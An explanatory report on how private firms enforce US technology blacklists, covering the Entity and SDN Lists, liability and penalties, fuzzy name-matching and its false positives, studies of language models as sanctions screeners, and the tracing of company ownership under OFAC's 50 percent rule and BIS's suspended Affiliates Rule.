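# Private screening and overcompliance in the enforcement of technology blacklists

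## How a government list becomes a private refusal

A technology blacklist is a public list of firms and people to whom a government restricts the supply of sensitive goods, software or know-how. Two agencies publish the main US lists. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls and keeps the Entity List. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs financial sanctions and keeps the list of Specially Designated Nationals, or SDN List. Officials choose the names, but private firms such as chip sellers, banks, carriers and cloud providers do most of the refusing. These firms are gatekeepers, meaning they can block a violation by withholding goods or services that the wrongdoer needs.

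Suppose a trading company in Southeast Asia, a new customer, orders a hundred AI servers for $30 million from a server maker in California and says they are for a data centre it is fitting out. If servers of this type need no licence for that country, no official has to approve the sale, but its legality still depends on who the buyer is, who else handles the goods and who will end up using them. The seller has to work that out from an order form, a website and whatever else it chooses to ask for.

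### What each list forbids

Four lists matter most for this order. They run from mild to severe:

| List | Agency | What it covers | If the buyer of the servers is on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified List | BIS | All goods under US export rules | The seller may ship, but only after resolving the doubt and getting a signed statement from the buyer |
| Military End-User List | BIS | A schedule of goods in the regulations | The seller needs a licence if the servers are on the schedule |
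| Entity List | BIS | The goods named in each entry, often everything under US export rules | The seller needs a licence, which BIS usually refuses |
| SDN List | OFAC | Almost any dealing by a US person | No sale and no payment, and US persons must freeze the buyer's property |

An Entity List entry is narrower than an embargo. It requires a licence for exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but only for items "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. These are roughly American goods and technology wherever they are, plus some foreign products that depend on American inputs. According to the *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated in November 2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), some entries cover all such items and others only a few. An American company may still buy from a listed firm, or work with a listed university on basic research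 that both are free to publish. But BIS treats any dealing with a listed party as a red flag, a fact that should make a seller suspect a prohibited user or use and that creates a duty to inquire. For the items an entry covers, the most common licensing policy is a presumption of denial, so the licence requirement comes close to a ban.

An exporter needs a licence whenever a listed party is the purchaser, forwarding agent, consignee or end user, so the Californian firm would need one even if only the freight forwarder were on the list. BIS also lists some addresses without naming a party, where it sees a high risk of diversion (delivery to a different user or country from the one declared). Any item the entry covers needs a licence if it is going to such an address, whoever the tenant is.

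The Military End-User List covers a narrower range of goods. Its schedule, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, lists them item by item, starting with bulk shipments of depleted uranium. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on end-user and end-use controls and U.S. person controls* warns, however, that the list of names is not exhaustive and that sellers must find out for themselves whether an unlisted customer is a military end user.

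BIS puts parties on the Unverified List when it has tried and failed to confirm that they are what they say they are. Anyone selling to a listed party loses access to licence exceptions and, where no licence is required, must get a signed statement from that party before shipping (eCFR).

SDN status is far more restrictive. The legal scholar Verdier notes in *Sanctions Overcompliance* that it bars US persons from virtually any transaction with the target. The ban covers printer paper as well as AI servers. OFAC's 50 percent rule extends it to companies at least half owned by listed parties. The two agencies also issue licences separately, so when a party is on both the Entity List and the SDN List, a licence from OFAC does not replace the one from BIS.

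### One order and four gatekeepers

Suppose the trading company is buying for a Chinese computing firm that has just been added to the Entity List. A committee chaired by Commerce, with members from State, Defense and Energy, approved the entry. The committee needs reasonable cause to believe that the firm's activities are, or risk becoming, contrary to US national security or foreign policy, even if the firm has broken no American rule. BIS publishes the name, any aliases, the addresses and the licence terms in the Federal Register and emails subscribers. The name also goes into the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the lists of Commerce, State and the Treasury. The government's role then ends unless someone applies for a licence or an investigator takes an interest.

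The seller knows the order's purchaser, delivery address, forwarder and stated use. It compares these with the lists, a step known as screening, and finds nothing because the trading company is not on them. Due diligence, meaning inquiry beyond list matching, might expose the buyer by examining whether a company with this history plausibly needs a hundred AI servers and whether the data centre exists. The seller has more power than anyone else in the chain, since it can ask for documents, insist on a site visit or decline the order without giving a reason.

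The buyer's bank and the seller's bank see a payment of $30 million, the two account holders and perhaps an invoice number. Unless a bank is also financing the trade, it may never learn that the money is for servers. The Entity List does not itself forbid the payment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a wire transfer involving a listed party is lawful unless it is connected to an unlawful transaction, but a bank that finances an export it knows is illegal commits its own violation. If the payer were an SDN, an American bank would have to block the money.

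The carrier knows the shipper, the consignee, the address, the weight and someone else's description of the goods. It can hold the crates or send them back, but it usually cannot tell whose software will run on the machines.

The data centre operator is last in the chain. It can see the installed servers, the tenant who pays for power, and perhaps who logs on, which the earlier firms could not. It can refuse space or maintenance, but by then the goods are already abroad, and the operator may have no American owners, staff or bank account. Firms later in the chain therefore tend to know more about the real user, while the American government has less power over them. Any of the four firms could stop the sale, but none sees all of it, and they do not normally share what they know.

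### Why the government leaves it to firms

Verdier gives two reasons why the state relies on banks and multinationals. These firms fall under US jurisdiction, so the government can easily secure their obedience, both legally and practically, and they can run compliance systems that in effect carry out the sanctions for it. They also hold the customer records. An official who wanted to know what the trading company had ordered and where it wanted the goods sent would have to ask the seller.

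In testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, *FY27 BIS Budget*, BIS head Kessler (2026) put the enforcement unit at $122 million and 299 positions, with 25 officials stationed overseas. The Census Bureau has in recent years counted more than a quarter of a million American exporting companies, or over 800 for each enforcement position, not counting re-exporters abroad. Most of those companies ship nothing sensitive. Even so, Kessler told the committee that investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, that resources were "spread too thin" and that the unit ought to be "orders of magnitude larger". The ratio of companies to staff supports this complaint, though an agency head defending a budget request has an incentive to make it.

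Congress provided $235 million for BIS as a whole in fiscal 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee. The latest total from GAO, the congressional audit office, is 585 funded positions across the bureau in 2024, up from 403 in 2013. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last attempted a bureau-wide one in 2016.

BIS may get more money. The administration has asked for $301 million and 669 positions for enforcement, with 65 officials overseas. For the whole bureau, the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would provide $450 million, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million. Neither bill has become law, and *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith 2026) reports that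 a stopgap measure holds agencies at 2026 levels through 11 December 2026. Even with 669 enforcement positions, there would be more than 370 exporters for each one. At any budget now under discussion, BIS will depend on firms to do the checking and will punish some of those that do not.

### Liability and penalties

Civil liability under OFAC sanctions does not depend on fault. A US person who deals with an SDN violates the sanctions even if it did not know, and had no reason to know, who the other party was. Care and good faith can only reduce the penalty. Criminal liability, by contrast, requires wilfulness. Indirect exports are a partial exception to the civil rule. Verdier cites *Epsilon Electronics*, a 2017 appeals court case, for OFAC's position that a US party shipping goods to a third country is liable if it had "knowledge or reason to know" that they would go on to a sanctioned country.

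Export controls use both standards. An exporter that sends covered goods to an Entity List party without a licence commits a civil violation regardless of what it knew. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court accepted this kind of strict liability under the predecessor statute. Other prohibitions apply only to those who act with "knowledge". These include many controls on end use, such as the ban on unlicensed supply to a chemical weapons programme, and General Prohibition Ten, which forbids anyone to finance, move or service an item knowing that its export breaks the rules.

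The regulations define "knowledge" to include awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. A seller who notices that the trading company's address is a flat above a shop and decides not to ask about it is in much the same position as one who knew.

In the server sale, the Californian firm has in principle committed a civil violation even if the trading company deceived it, because the end user was a listed firm. The carrier and the data centre can be liable under General Prohibition Ten if they knew about the violation or deliberately avoided finding out. An American bank handling the $30 million wire is liable without fault if the payer is an SDN, but only with knowledge if the payer is on the Entity List.

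The maximum civil penalties for sanctions and export control violations are nearly identical. OFAC's notice in the Federal Register (2025) sets $377,700 per violation under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most sanctions programmes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* gives $374,474 for export control. Under both statutes, the maximum is twice the value of the transaction if that is greater, so the server order could bring a fine of up to $60 million. These 2025 amounts were not raised for 2026. OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* dropped the yearly increase because a lapse in government funding had left the White House budget office without the October 2025 price data. Criminal violations of either statute carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

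BIS can also deny a company its export privileges, which may frighten an exporter more than the fine. A denied firm may not take part in any transaction covered by the export rules, and nobody else may take part in one with it. BIS can issue a temporary denial order without hearing the firm first, for up to 180 days at a time, and can renew it. It puts denied firms on another list, the Denied Persons List, and relies on other gatekeepers to enforce the sanction.

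Until recently the maximum penalties mattered little, because BIS seldom collected much. Kessler reported total penalties of $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025. One settlement, with the equipment maker Applied Materials over the illegal transshipment of chipmaking machinery, was $252 million, more than the bureau's annual budget. A House bill would raise the maximum to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction, according to the Office of Congressman Keith Self's *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement of U.S. Export Control* (2025). *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that government training and outreach to help firms with the rules have slowed as fines have climbed.

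### Refusing too much and too little

Firms in this position both undercomply and overcomply. Overcompliance means refusing business that the applicable rules permit, because of those rules. Verdier distinguishes three forms, and the server trade offers an example of each. A seller may stop all dealings with an Entity List firm, including purchases that no rule forbids. It may turn away an unlisted company because one of the company's executives is listed. A bank with no American connection may refuse the payment, although US law does not bind it.

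In de-risking, a firm drops or refuses whole categories of customers or countries instead of judging each case. For example, a distributor might stop selling servers to any trading company in a region. The term comes from banking and the rules against money laundering.

Undercompliance means failing to do what the rules require, through negligence or by choice. The seller may never run the search, or may find that the delivery address is on the Entity List and ship anyway. The same firm can also overcomply, dropping an honest customer whose name resembles a listed one while it fills the trading company's order.

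## Matching names against the lists

The server maker in California runs the names on its order through screening software. Suppose the order form names an end user, Huaxing Technology Ltd., and the Entity List contains a different company, Huaxin Technology Limited (both are invented). The software scores how alike the two names are, and an employee looks into the pair only if the score is high enough.

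### From the list feed to the decision

The software checks names against a copy of the lists, which the firm or its vendor has to keep current. It won't match a newly listed company until someone loads the latest version. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), has assessed more than 150 firms since 2022. The FCA's *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026) reports that about two-thirds said they load changes within a day. It also reports errors and omissions in lists from vendors.

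The official entries can be wrong too. Reuters reviewed almost 100 Chinese and Hong Kong companies that BIS had added to the Entity List in 2023 and 2024 and found 26 inaccurate entries, according to Newswav's *US entity list contains many inaccuracies for China, HK firms*. One entry gave the address of a warehouse of locks and hinges. The owner said BIS had confused her business with a similarly named firm.

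The software then normalises the text by putting names into a standard form. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a Federal Reserve Board working paper, describes a routine that converts everything to lower case, deletes punctuation and expands abbreviations. It has 17 substitutions for company names, such as "ltd" to "limited", and 37 for addresses. Such rules can introduce errors. One that expands "st" to "street" will also change the "St." in St. Mary's Lane. But company names vary so much that a system without them would do worse. *Presenting Terrorizer* (2024), a study of patent records, counted 424 versions of Hitachi's name and 325 of Samsung's, including subsidiaries.

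Next the software selects candidates for detailed comparison. A bank with a million customers and a list of 20,000 names would need 20 billion comparisons to check every pair. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenSanctions avoids this when it looks for duplicates in its public database of sanctioned parties. An index picks out records that share short runs of letters, a passport number, a tax number or a telephone number, and the software compares only those in detail. If a screening system drops a listed party at this stage, the later steps never examine it and no alert appears.

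Each remaining pair gets a similarity score, usually from 0 to 100. For individuals, the score may include facts besides the name. Kim and Yang (2024), in *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening*, report that Dutch banks commonly give the name 70% of the weight and the date and place of birth 15% each, with no credit for a date that is nearly right. A customer who shares a listed person's name but was born on another day in another town therefore scores 70, and so does a listed person whose date and place of birth the bank didn't record. The FCA found customer records with missing or placeholder dates of birth.

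A pair that reaches the firm's chosen threshold produces an alert. OFAC (2014) declines to recommend a threshold and tells users of its search tool to set one according to their own risks. Most customers of one product for exporters choose 80%, according to Thomson Reuters' *DPS Search Engine*, while one of the algorithms described in OpenSanctions' *Tuning the matching algorithm* assumes 70%. These figures are hard to compare because each product calculates its score differently.

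The order or payment then waits for a human reviewer, even if the match is false. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats a near match with the Entity List as a red flag and recommends checking the company's address, officers, business activities and contact details. It also tells exporters to treat two addresses as the same if spelling differences, such as "FaYuen Street" and "Fa-Yuan Street", leave them unsure. The reviewer either clears the alert, which releases the order, or passes it to a specialist, who may refuse the order, apply for a licence or, if the party is an SDN, freeze the money. About 44% of firms told the FCA that they resolve name alerts within one working day on average, but more than a quarter take three to five days.

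### Scoring two company names

Levenshtein distance, also called edit distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one name into another. Huaxin becomes Huaxing with one insertion, so the distance is 1. Dividing the distance by the length of the longer name and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score, in this case 1 − 1/7 = 0.86, or 86 out of 100.

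Jaro-Winkler counts shared letters instead. Two letters match if they are the same and sit in nearly the same place, which for names this short means within two positions of each other. For names of *a* and *b* letters, with *m* matching letters and *t* swaps needed to put those letters in the same order, the Jaro score is:

J = (m/a + m/b + (m − t)/m) / 3

All six letters of Huaxin match in order, so J = (6/6 + 6/7 + 6/6) / 3 = 0.952. Winkler's addition raises the score for names that start with the same letters. Each matching letter at the start, up to four, adds a tenth of the difference between J and 1. Here that adds 0.4 × 0.048, for a final score of 0.971, or 97 out of 100.

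Yet Huaxin (华信) and Huaxing (华兴) are different names. Suppose that the listed firm, 华信, also trades in Hong Kong under the Cantonese reading of the same two characters, Wah Shun. Ignoring the space, the scores are:

| Compared with Huaxin | Same firm? | Edits | Levenshtein score | Levenshtein score with "technology limited" added | Jaro-Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huaxing | No | 1 | 86 | 96 | 97 |
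| Wah Shun | Yes | 6 | 14 | 77 | 53 |

At a threshold of 80, both methods flag the wrong company and miss the right one. Including the generic words makes the matching worse, because they count as much as the distinctive part. Any seven-letter name followed by "technology limited" would score at least 73 against the listed firm, close to the 77 that the firm itself scores under its Cantonese name.

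OFAC's public search tool partly deals with this by scoring words separately. According to OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, it compares whole names using Jaro-Winkler, then compares individual words using both Jaro-Winkler and a phonetic algorithm called Soundex, and reports the higher of the two results. Allen and Hatfield note that the tool now also uses edit distance. Soundex would not match Huaxin with Wah Shun, because its codes keep each word's first letter.

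### Why Chinese names are hard

Pinyin, the standard way of writing Mandarin in Latin letters, usually appears without tone marks, so 华信, 华新 and 华鑫 all become Huaxin, and three unrelated companies can match with a perfect score of 100. Cantonese spellings can cause the opposite error, a missed match, as in the case of Wah Shun. A company may also translate part of its name or choose an unrelated English one. Some characters have several readings, and *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026), a study of authors' names, found that conversion software spells these characters inconsistently.

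Searching in Chinese would remove much of the ambiguity. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) searched Chinese patent records for distinctive stems such as 华为 (Huawei). A single stem matched both the headquarters and the subsidiaries that carry the name, and patents from small unrelated firms made up well under 0.1% of those attributed to any organisation. But this method requires a list that includes Chinese characters. Morgan Lewis' *Conducting Effective Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Diligence on Non-Latin-Based Entities* (2023) found that none of the seven US lists it compared, including the Entity List and the SDN List, regularly included them. Entity List entries also lacked registration numbers.

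The law firm advises sellers to ask for the customer's business licence, which often shows its legal name, and for its social credit code, the number under which a Chinese company is registered. The Entity List includes neither Chinese names nor these codes, so the reviewer must find the listed firm's Chinese name elsewhere before comparing it with the customer's. A cautious reviewer who cannot find it has a reason to refuse the order.

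Even perfect name matching would miss an unlisted subsidiary with a different name, or a front company that changes its name. StratNews Global quotes Matthew Borman, a former senior BIS official, on the front companies that make up many of the entries: "they can move to a different address with a different name".

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 parties, of whom 50 are listed. Its system raises an alert on 95% of the listed parties and on 1% of the others. It finds about 48 of the 50 (0.95 × 50 = 47.5) and produces about 10,000 false positives (0.01 × 999,950), so only one alert in roughly 210 is a true match. This is called the base-rate problem. Because unlisted parties outnumber listed ones by 20,000 to 1, even a small error rate among them produces far more false alerts than true ones. At ten minutes an alert, reviewing them all would take almost 1,700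 hours, or about a year's work for one person.

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The middle row below is the system just described, and the rates in the other two are assumptions chosen to show the pattern:

| Threshold | Listed parties detected | False-positive rate | Listed parties found | Listed parties missed | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 5% | 49 | 1 | 50,000 |
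| Middle | 95% | 1% | 47–48 | 2–3 | 10,000 |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 40 | 10 | 1,000 |

Compared with the middle threshold, the low one catches one or two more listed parties but produces 40,000 more false alerts. The high one produces 9,000 fewer false alerts but misses another seven or eight listed parties.

Real systems show the same imbalance. Kim and Yang put false positives at over 90% of all alerts. Among firms with automated or repeat screening, 95% told the FCA that they had not found a true match among their clients since 2022, so a reviewer at such a firm may clear alerts for years without seeing one. This may be because few sanctioned people approach these firms, or because the systems miss them.

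### Language models as screeners

Allen and Hatfield tested whether large language models judge names and addresses better than fuzzy matching methods such as Levenshtein and Jaro-Winkler. They took 260 organisation names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists and paired each with four strings: an identical one, an unrelated one, a harmless variant and a near miss. For "Havin Bank Limited", the harmless variant was "Havin Bank Ltd" and the near miss was "Haven Banking Co." Four larger and four smaller models from Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and Amazon rated each of the 2,756 pairs from 0 to 100.

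The fuzzy methods gave harmless variants and near misses similar scores, so no threshold could separate them well. The language models mostly gave scores close to 0 or 100, and moving the threshold between 80 and 95 made little difference. Compared with the best fuzzy method, both the larger and smaller models found 11% more true matches. The larger models produced 92% fewer false positives, and the smaller ones produced 80% fewer.

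The larger language models were also much slower, taking an average of three minutes for 400 comparisons that fuzzy matching finished in about seven milliseconds. Allen and Hatfield therefore built a cascade that accepts identical strings at once and computes a fuzzy score for the other pairs. It rejects pairs that score below 45, accepts those above 98 and sends only the rest to a language model. This cut running time by 45% with no loss of accuracy, and using only the fastest models halved it again.

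These gains may not fully carry over to the server maker. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote the name variants, which may not resemble those that real evaders use. The test left out the names of individuals, and its ten countries all use the Latin alphabet, whereas the most common languages of origin on OFAC's lists, according to Allen and Hatfield, are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. Half the test pairs were true matches, compared with one party in 20,000 at the imaginary bank. If the 92% reduction did hold at the bank, 10,000 false alerts would fall to 800, which is still about 17 for every true one. The 11% gain could not hold there, because the bank already finds 95% of its listed parties.

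Newer tests use harder names. Smith and colleagues released 755,540 pairs of real records, about two-thirds of them judged by analysts at OpenSanctions and the rest derived automatically from those judgments. On samples from this set, OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher found 99.4% of true matches but also wrongly accepted about six in ten of the different pairs. For example, it gave a score of 0.98 out of 1 to two men named Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons, although they had different fathers and identity numbers. GPT-4o found 99.1% of true matches and wrongly accepted only about 4% of the different pairs. Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model, missed 8% of true matches, which is the more dangerous kind of error. The language models' mistakes were concentrated in pairs with names in different scripts or small discrepancies, such as dates one day apart.

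Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested both candidate selection and review using 7,103 entries for individuals on the UK and EU lists and 12,200 synthetic customers. Some of these customers were listed people with their names spelled as a Turkish bank might record them. Fuzzy matching found every exact name but only 69% of the Turkish spellings of Arabic names. Also comparing the names' embeddings, which are numerical representations learned by a model, raised that to 74%, so the other 26% never reached a reviewer.

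Three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own machines, then reviewed the alerts. For every 1,000 customers screened, they sent between 0.6 and 16.9 innocent ones to a senior investigator, compared with 24.4 under a simple date-of-birth rule. They also cleared about 2% of the listed people whom fuzzy matching had caught. The models passed Huyut's preregistered safety test, but only because 21 synthetic customers had faulty dates. Once he removed those customers, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed. One model often described the evidence correctly but cleared the person anyway. Huyut concludes that ordinary code should compare the dates and that people should check a sample of the alerts a model dismisses.

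OpenSanctions has adopted a more cautious arrangement for its own database, described in its article *How LLMs are changing screening*. One model proposes a decision, a second looks for reasons to distrust it, and a person settles any disagreement.

Models can also do worse when names are written in a different script. *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal et al., 2026) tested the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 601 pairs of names in Latin letters and again in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. The model recognised 35.1% of the same-person pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari. Current frontier models may not fail in the same way, but none of these studies gives separate results for Chinese company names, which matter most for AI chips. For now, the evidence is stronger for using language models to sort alerts, with a person checking those they dismiss, than for relying on them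 to find listed parties.

### Regulators' tests and two failures

By July 2022 the FCA had begun testing firms' screening systems with a synthetic data set, according to the trade body UK Finance. The FCA published results in May 2026. When names matched the UK list exactly, 90% of alerts identified the right party. When names had minor changes, such as a different spelling, the share fell to 75%. Both figures are shares of the alerts raised, so they do not show how many listed names produced no alert. Results improved as the programme went on. The tests covered financial firms and the UK list, so they do not measure how well a chip distributor screens against the Entity List.

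Some of the failures had simple causes. Some systems excluded one-word names or names containing digits by default. Others had a character limit, and longer names failed without an alert. Honorifics and other titles pulled match scores below the threshold. In several cases the firm had to ask its vendor why a name had not produced an alert. People also made mistakes. Analysts at one wholesale bank, under pressure to meet internal targets, skipped mandatory escalation steps and missed a link to a sanctioned shipowner.

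Sanctions software can miss a person whose name is spelled differently on the official list. In February 2023, a person under UK sanctions opened an account at Bank of Scotland with a British passport, and the software raised no alert. According to *Imposition of Monetary Penalty* (2026), published by OFSI, the UK Treasury's sanctions office, the passport differed from the official list by two characters in the forename, one in the surname and a missing middle name. OFSI described the changed letters as common equivalents in transliteration from Russian.

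The bank's separate check for politicians and other public figures did raise an alert the next day, because it used a commercial list that included the variant. A reviewer took up the alert 13 days later and found that the customer was on a sanctions list, but wrongly concluded that Britain had since removed the name. The account received another £75,000 before the bank restricted it. OFSI fined the bank £160,000.

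Starling Bank had a more basic fault. From July 2017 its software compared individual customers only with listed people who had British citizenship or residence. They made up 39 of the 3,088 people on the UK list, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). The regulator pointed out in March 2021 that the bank was checking only people with known links to the UK. Starling found the misconfiguration in January 2023, when a review showed that the system had produced no sanctions alerts on individual customers for seven months. By then at least one sanctioned person had opened an account.

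The FCA fined Starling £28,959,426 for its sanctions controls and for opening more than 54,000 accounts for high-risk customers after agreeing not to. After correcting the software, the bank rescreened its 3.5 million customers and got about 48,000 alerts, equal to 1.4% of customers and close to the rate assumed for the imaginary bank. It also rescreened 3,988,143 past payments and got 795,712 alerts, about one for every five payments. Starling finished reviewing these in September 2024 and reported the potential breaches it found to the authorities.

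## Tracing who owns a customer

Suppose the Chinese computing firm behind the server order set up the trading company a month after BIS listed the firm, and owns all of it. The new company has its own name, address and registration number, so name matching will not flag it. Its only link to the listed parent is the shareholding, which the seller will learn of only if it appears in a public register or a data vendor's records, or if the customer discloses it.

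### New subsidiaries and shell companies

Some Chinese AI firms have formed subsidiaries soon after being added to the Entity List. Kharon, a company that sells data on restricted firms and their owners, gives two examples. BIS listed the AI chip designer Shanghai Biren and more than half a dozen of its subsidiaries in October 2023. Biren then formed two more, both of which registered chip design as part of their business. A year and a half later, neither faced any American restriction. Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer of language models, set up a wholly owned subsidiary with about $63 million in paid-in capital about five weeks after its own listing. Kharon does not report that any of the three new subsidiaries bought restricted technology, and they may have ordinary business purposes, but a seller who searched the lists for their names would have found nothing.

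That search result would also have been legally correct. Under the "legally distinct" standard that BIS has traditionally applied (Federal Register, 2025), a branch of a listed firm shares its restrictions, even under another name, but a separately incorporated subsidiary does not unless BIS lists it too. Nearly all entries also covered a company only in the country under which BIS listed it. For example, the Malaysian sales office of a company listed under China fell outside the restrictions unless BIS listed the office as well or there was information that the goods were for the Chinese company.

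Under this standard, a seller may deal with an unlisted subsidiary as long as the goods stay with that subsidiary. BIS kept adding subsidiaries to the list, but listed firms could always register new ones.

A shell company, which has no real business, can hide the connection completely. The computing firm could pay an agent to form one and ask an employee's cousin to hold the shares. The company's records would then list the cousin as the shareholder but not the beneficial owner, the individual who ultimately owns or controls the company.

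### Worked cases under OFAC's 50 percent rule

To apply its 50 percent rule, OFAC adds up the stakes that all blocked persons (SDNs and the companies the rule already covers) hold in a company, directly or indirectly. OFAC defines indirect ownership as ownership through another company, or several, in which blocked persons hold at least 50% in total. Here is how the rule works for a customer with one or two SDNs, P and Q, among its owners:

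| Who owns the customer | What counts towards 50% | Is the customer blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| P owns 30% and Q owns 25% | 30 + 25 = 55% | Yes |
| P owns 50% of company A, which owns 50% of the customer | All of A's 50% | Yes |
| P has cut a 50% stake to 49% | 49% | Not automatically |

Since it revised its guidance in August 2014, OFAC has added the 30% and 25% stakes together even if P and Q have no connection to each other.

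In the chain of two 50% stakes, the customer is blocked even though P's economic share of it is only 25%. P's 50% stake in company A makes A a blocked company, so all of A's shares in the customer count. With five such links in a row, P's economic share would be about 3%, and the company at the bottom would still be blocked. If P instead owned 49% of A, and A owned all of the customer, the customer would not be blocked, although P's economic share would be 49%. An analyst therefore has to test each link separately, starting from the listed owner, rather than multiply the percentages.

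Cutting the stake to 49% takes the customer outside OFAC's rule, even if P still chooses the board, because the rule covers ownership and not control. Britain's rule covers companies in which a sanctioned person owns more than 50%, as well as companies that the person controls by other means.

OFAC nevertheless tells firms to be careful with a company like this, because the company may be listed next and the sale of the 1% may be a sham. A careful seller would want to know who bought the shares, what they paid and whether P can buy them back. An American firm also cannot legally sign a contract with the company if P signs on the company's behalf. If a bank froze the company's money while P still owned half, the money stays frozen until OFAC releases it.

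### BIS adopts the test, then suspends it

BIS adopted the same threshold in its Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025. The rule extended the restrictions of the Entity List and the Military End-User List to any foreign company in which listed parties together held at least 50%. It did the same for companies owned by certain SDNs whom the export rules also restrict. The rule did not cover the Unverified List or the Denied Persons List. According to the Federal Register notice, BIS chose OFAC's threshold partly because exporters already knew how to apply it, but invited comments on whether it should be lower.

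Entity List entries differ in what they cover, so a company's listed owners can face different restrictions, which is rarely an issue with SDNs. Under BIS's rule, the company inherited the strictest owner's restrictions. In BIS's worked example, Company A needs a licence for everything under US export rules, and BIS presumes it will refuse one. Company B needs a licence only for specifically controlled goods, and BIS decides each application on its merits. A owns 35% of Company C and B owns 15%. Their stakes add up to 50%, so the rule covers C, and A's stricter terms apply to it. They would also apply if A owned 15% and B owned 35%, and by the same logic if A owned 1% and B owned 49%. If C owned half of Company D, D would inherit C's restrictions.

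Under the rule, if the server maker knew that a listed firm owned some of its customer but could not find out how much, it had to resolve the doubt, get a licence or find a licence exception before shipping. BIS treated this situation as a red flag (number 29 in its guidance). If the server maker knew that the stake was below 50%, it could sell, but a "significant" minority stake was also a red flag and called for more due diligence. BIS did not say what percentage was significant. Other ties, such as shared board members, were red flags too.

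A seller that knew of no listed owner could go ahead with the sale, but was strictly liable if listed parties turned out to own half of the customer. BIS said exporters had an affirmative duty to find out who owned the parties to a sale. It also acknowledged that the government's Consolidated Screening List would no longer include every company the restrictions covered. The law firm Paul, Weiss advised clients that exporters would in practice need a vendor or their own research to find the rest.

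The rule was in force for six weeks, during which a temporary licence exempted many sales within allied countries and many to joint ventures with American or allied companies. On 30 October 2025 the United States announced a pause as part of a trade deal with China. The lawyers Egan, Fisch and colleagues report in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that China agreed in return to suspend its new export controls on rare earths and related measures for the same period. The suspension began on 10 November and covered the whole rule, including its application to Russian and other non-Chinese firms. The final rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026.

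Shortly before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). At the same time, China extended the suspension of several of its own trade measures by two months, according to Ma's *China extends pause on US tariffs* (2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. The Affiliates Rule will come back after 10 January unless BIS acts again.

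For now, the two agencies treat subsidiaries differently. A company is blocked if an SDN owns half of it, but a wholly owned subsidiary of an Entity List firm can still buy American goods that its parent cannot.

### How many companies the rule would cover

All the broad estimates come from companies that sell ownership data and profit if exporters think the problem is large. WireScreen (2025) counted more than 20,000 Chinese entities that the Affiliates Rule covered, compared with roughly 1,300 China-related parties on the Entity List. Its total includes companies that have closed or had their registrations revoked, which are unlikely to place orders. It also found that only about a third of listed companies had an active subsidiary above the threshold, so a minority of large groups must account for most of the active subsidiaries that the rule covered. The Wire China, using WireScreen's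 data, found more than 130 majority-owned subsidiaries at two of these groups, Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC.

Sayari's *BIS50* (2025) puts the worldwide number at tens of thousands. Before BIS published the rule, Kharon put it at thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions. Most were in Russia and China, but hundreds were in trading centres such as Singapore, Switzerland and the European Union. Almost none had appeared on a government list. Even if the true number of active companies is well below 20,000, the rule would cover several times as many parties as are on the list.

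BIS's estimates add up to only about 250 additional licence applications in the first year. The number may be small because few of the affiliates buy anything that needs a licence, or because sellers would drop these customers instead of applying for licences that BIS would usually refuse.

A trade lawyer told Reuters that some listed firms might restructure to escape the rule and that "the game of whack-a-mole will continue". They could, for example, reduce their stake in a subsidiary to 49%. They would still give up more than they do by registering a new subsidiary today, because someone else would have to own the other 51%.

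### What ownership registers contain

A beneficial ownership register is an official record of the people who ultimately own or control companies. FATF, the body that sets standards against money laundering, requires governments to be able to identify these people, and many have set up registers to do so. The registers in the United States, the European Union and Britain differ in whom they cover and who may consult them.

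The American register now covers very few companies. Congress created it in the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, and companies began filing in January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business in an American state still had to file, and they no longer had to report American owners. Exporters could never search the register, because Congress reserved it for government agencies and, with the customer's consent, banks.

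A 2018 directive required European Union members to open their registers of companies' beneficial owners to the public. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access as a violation of privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and businesses that want to check a prospective partner for links to money laundering or related crimes. Member states had until July 2026 to write these access rules into national law.

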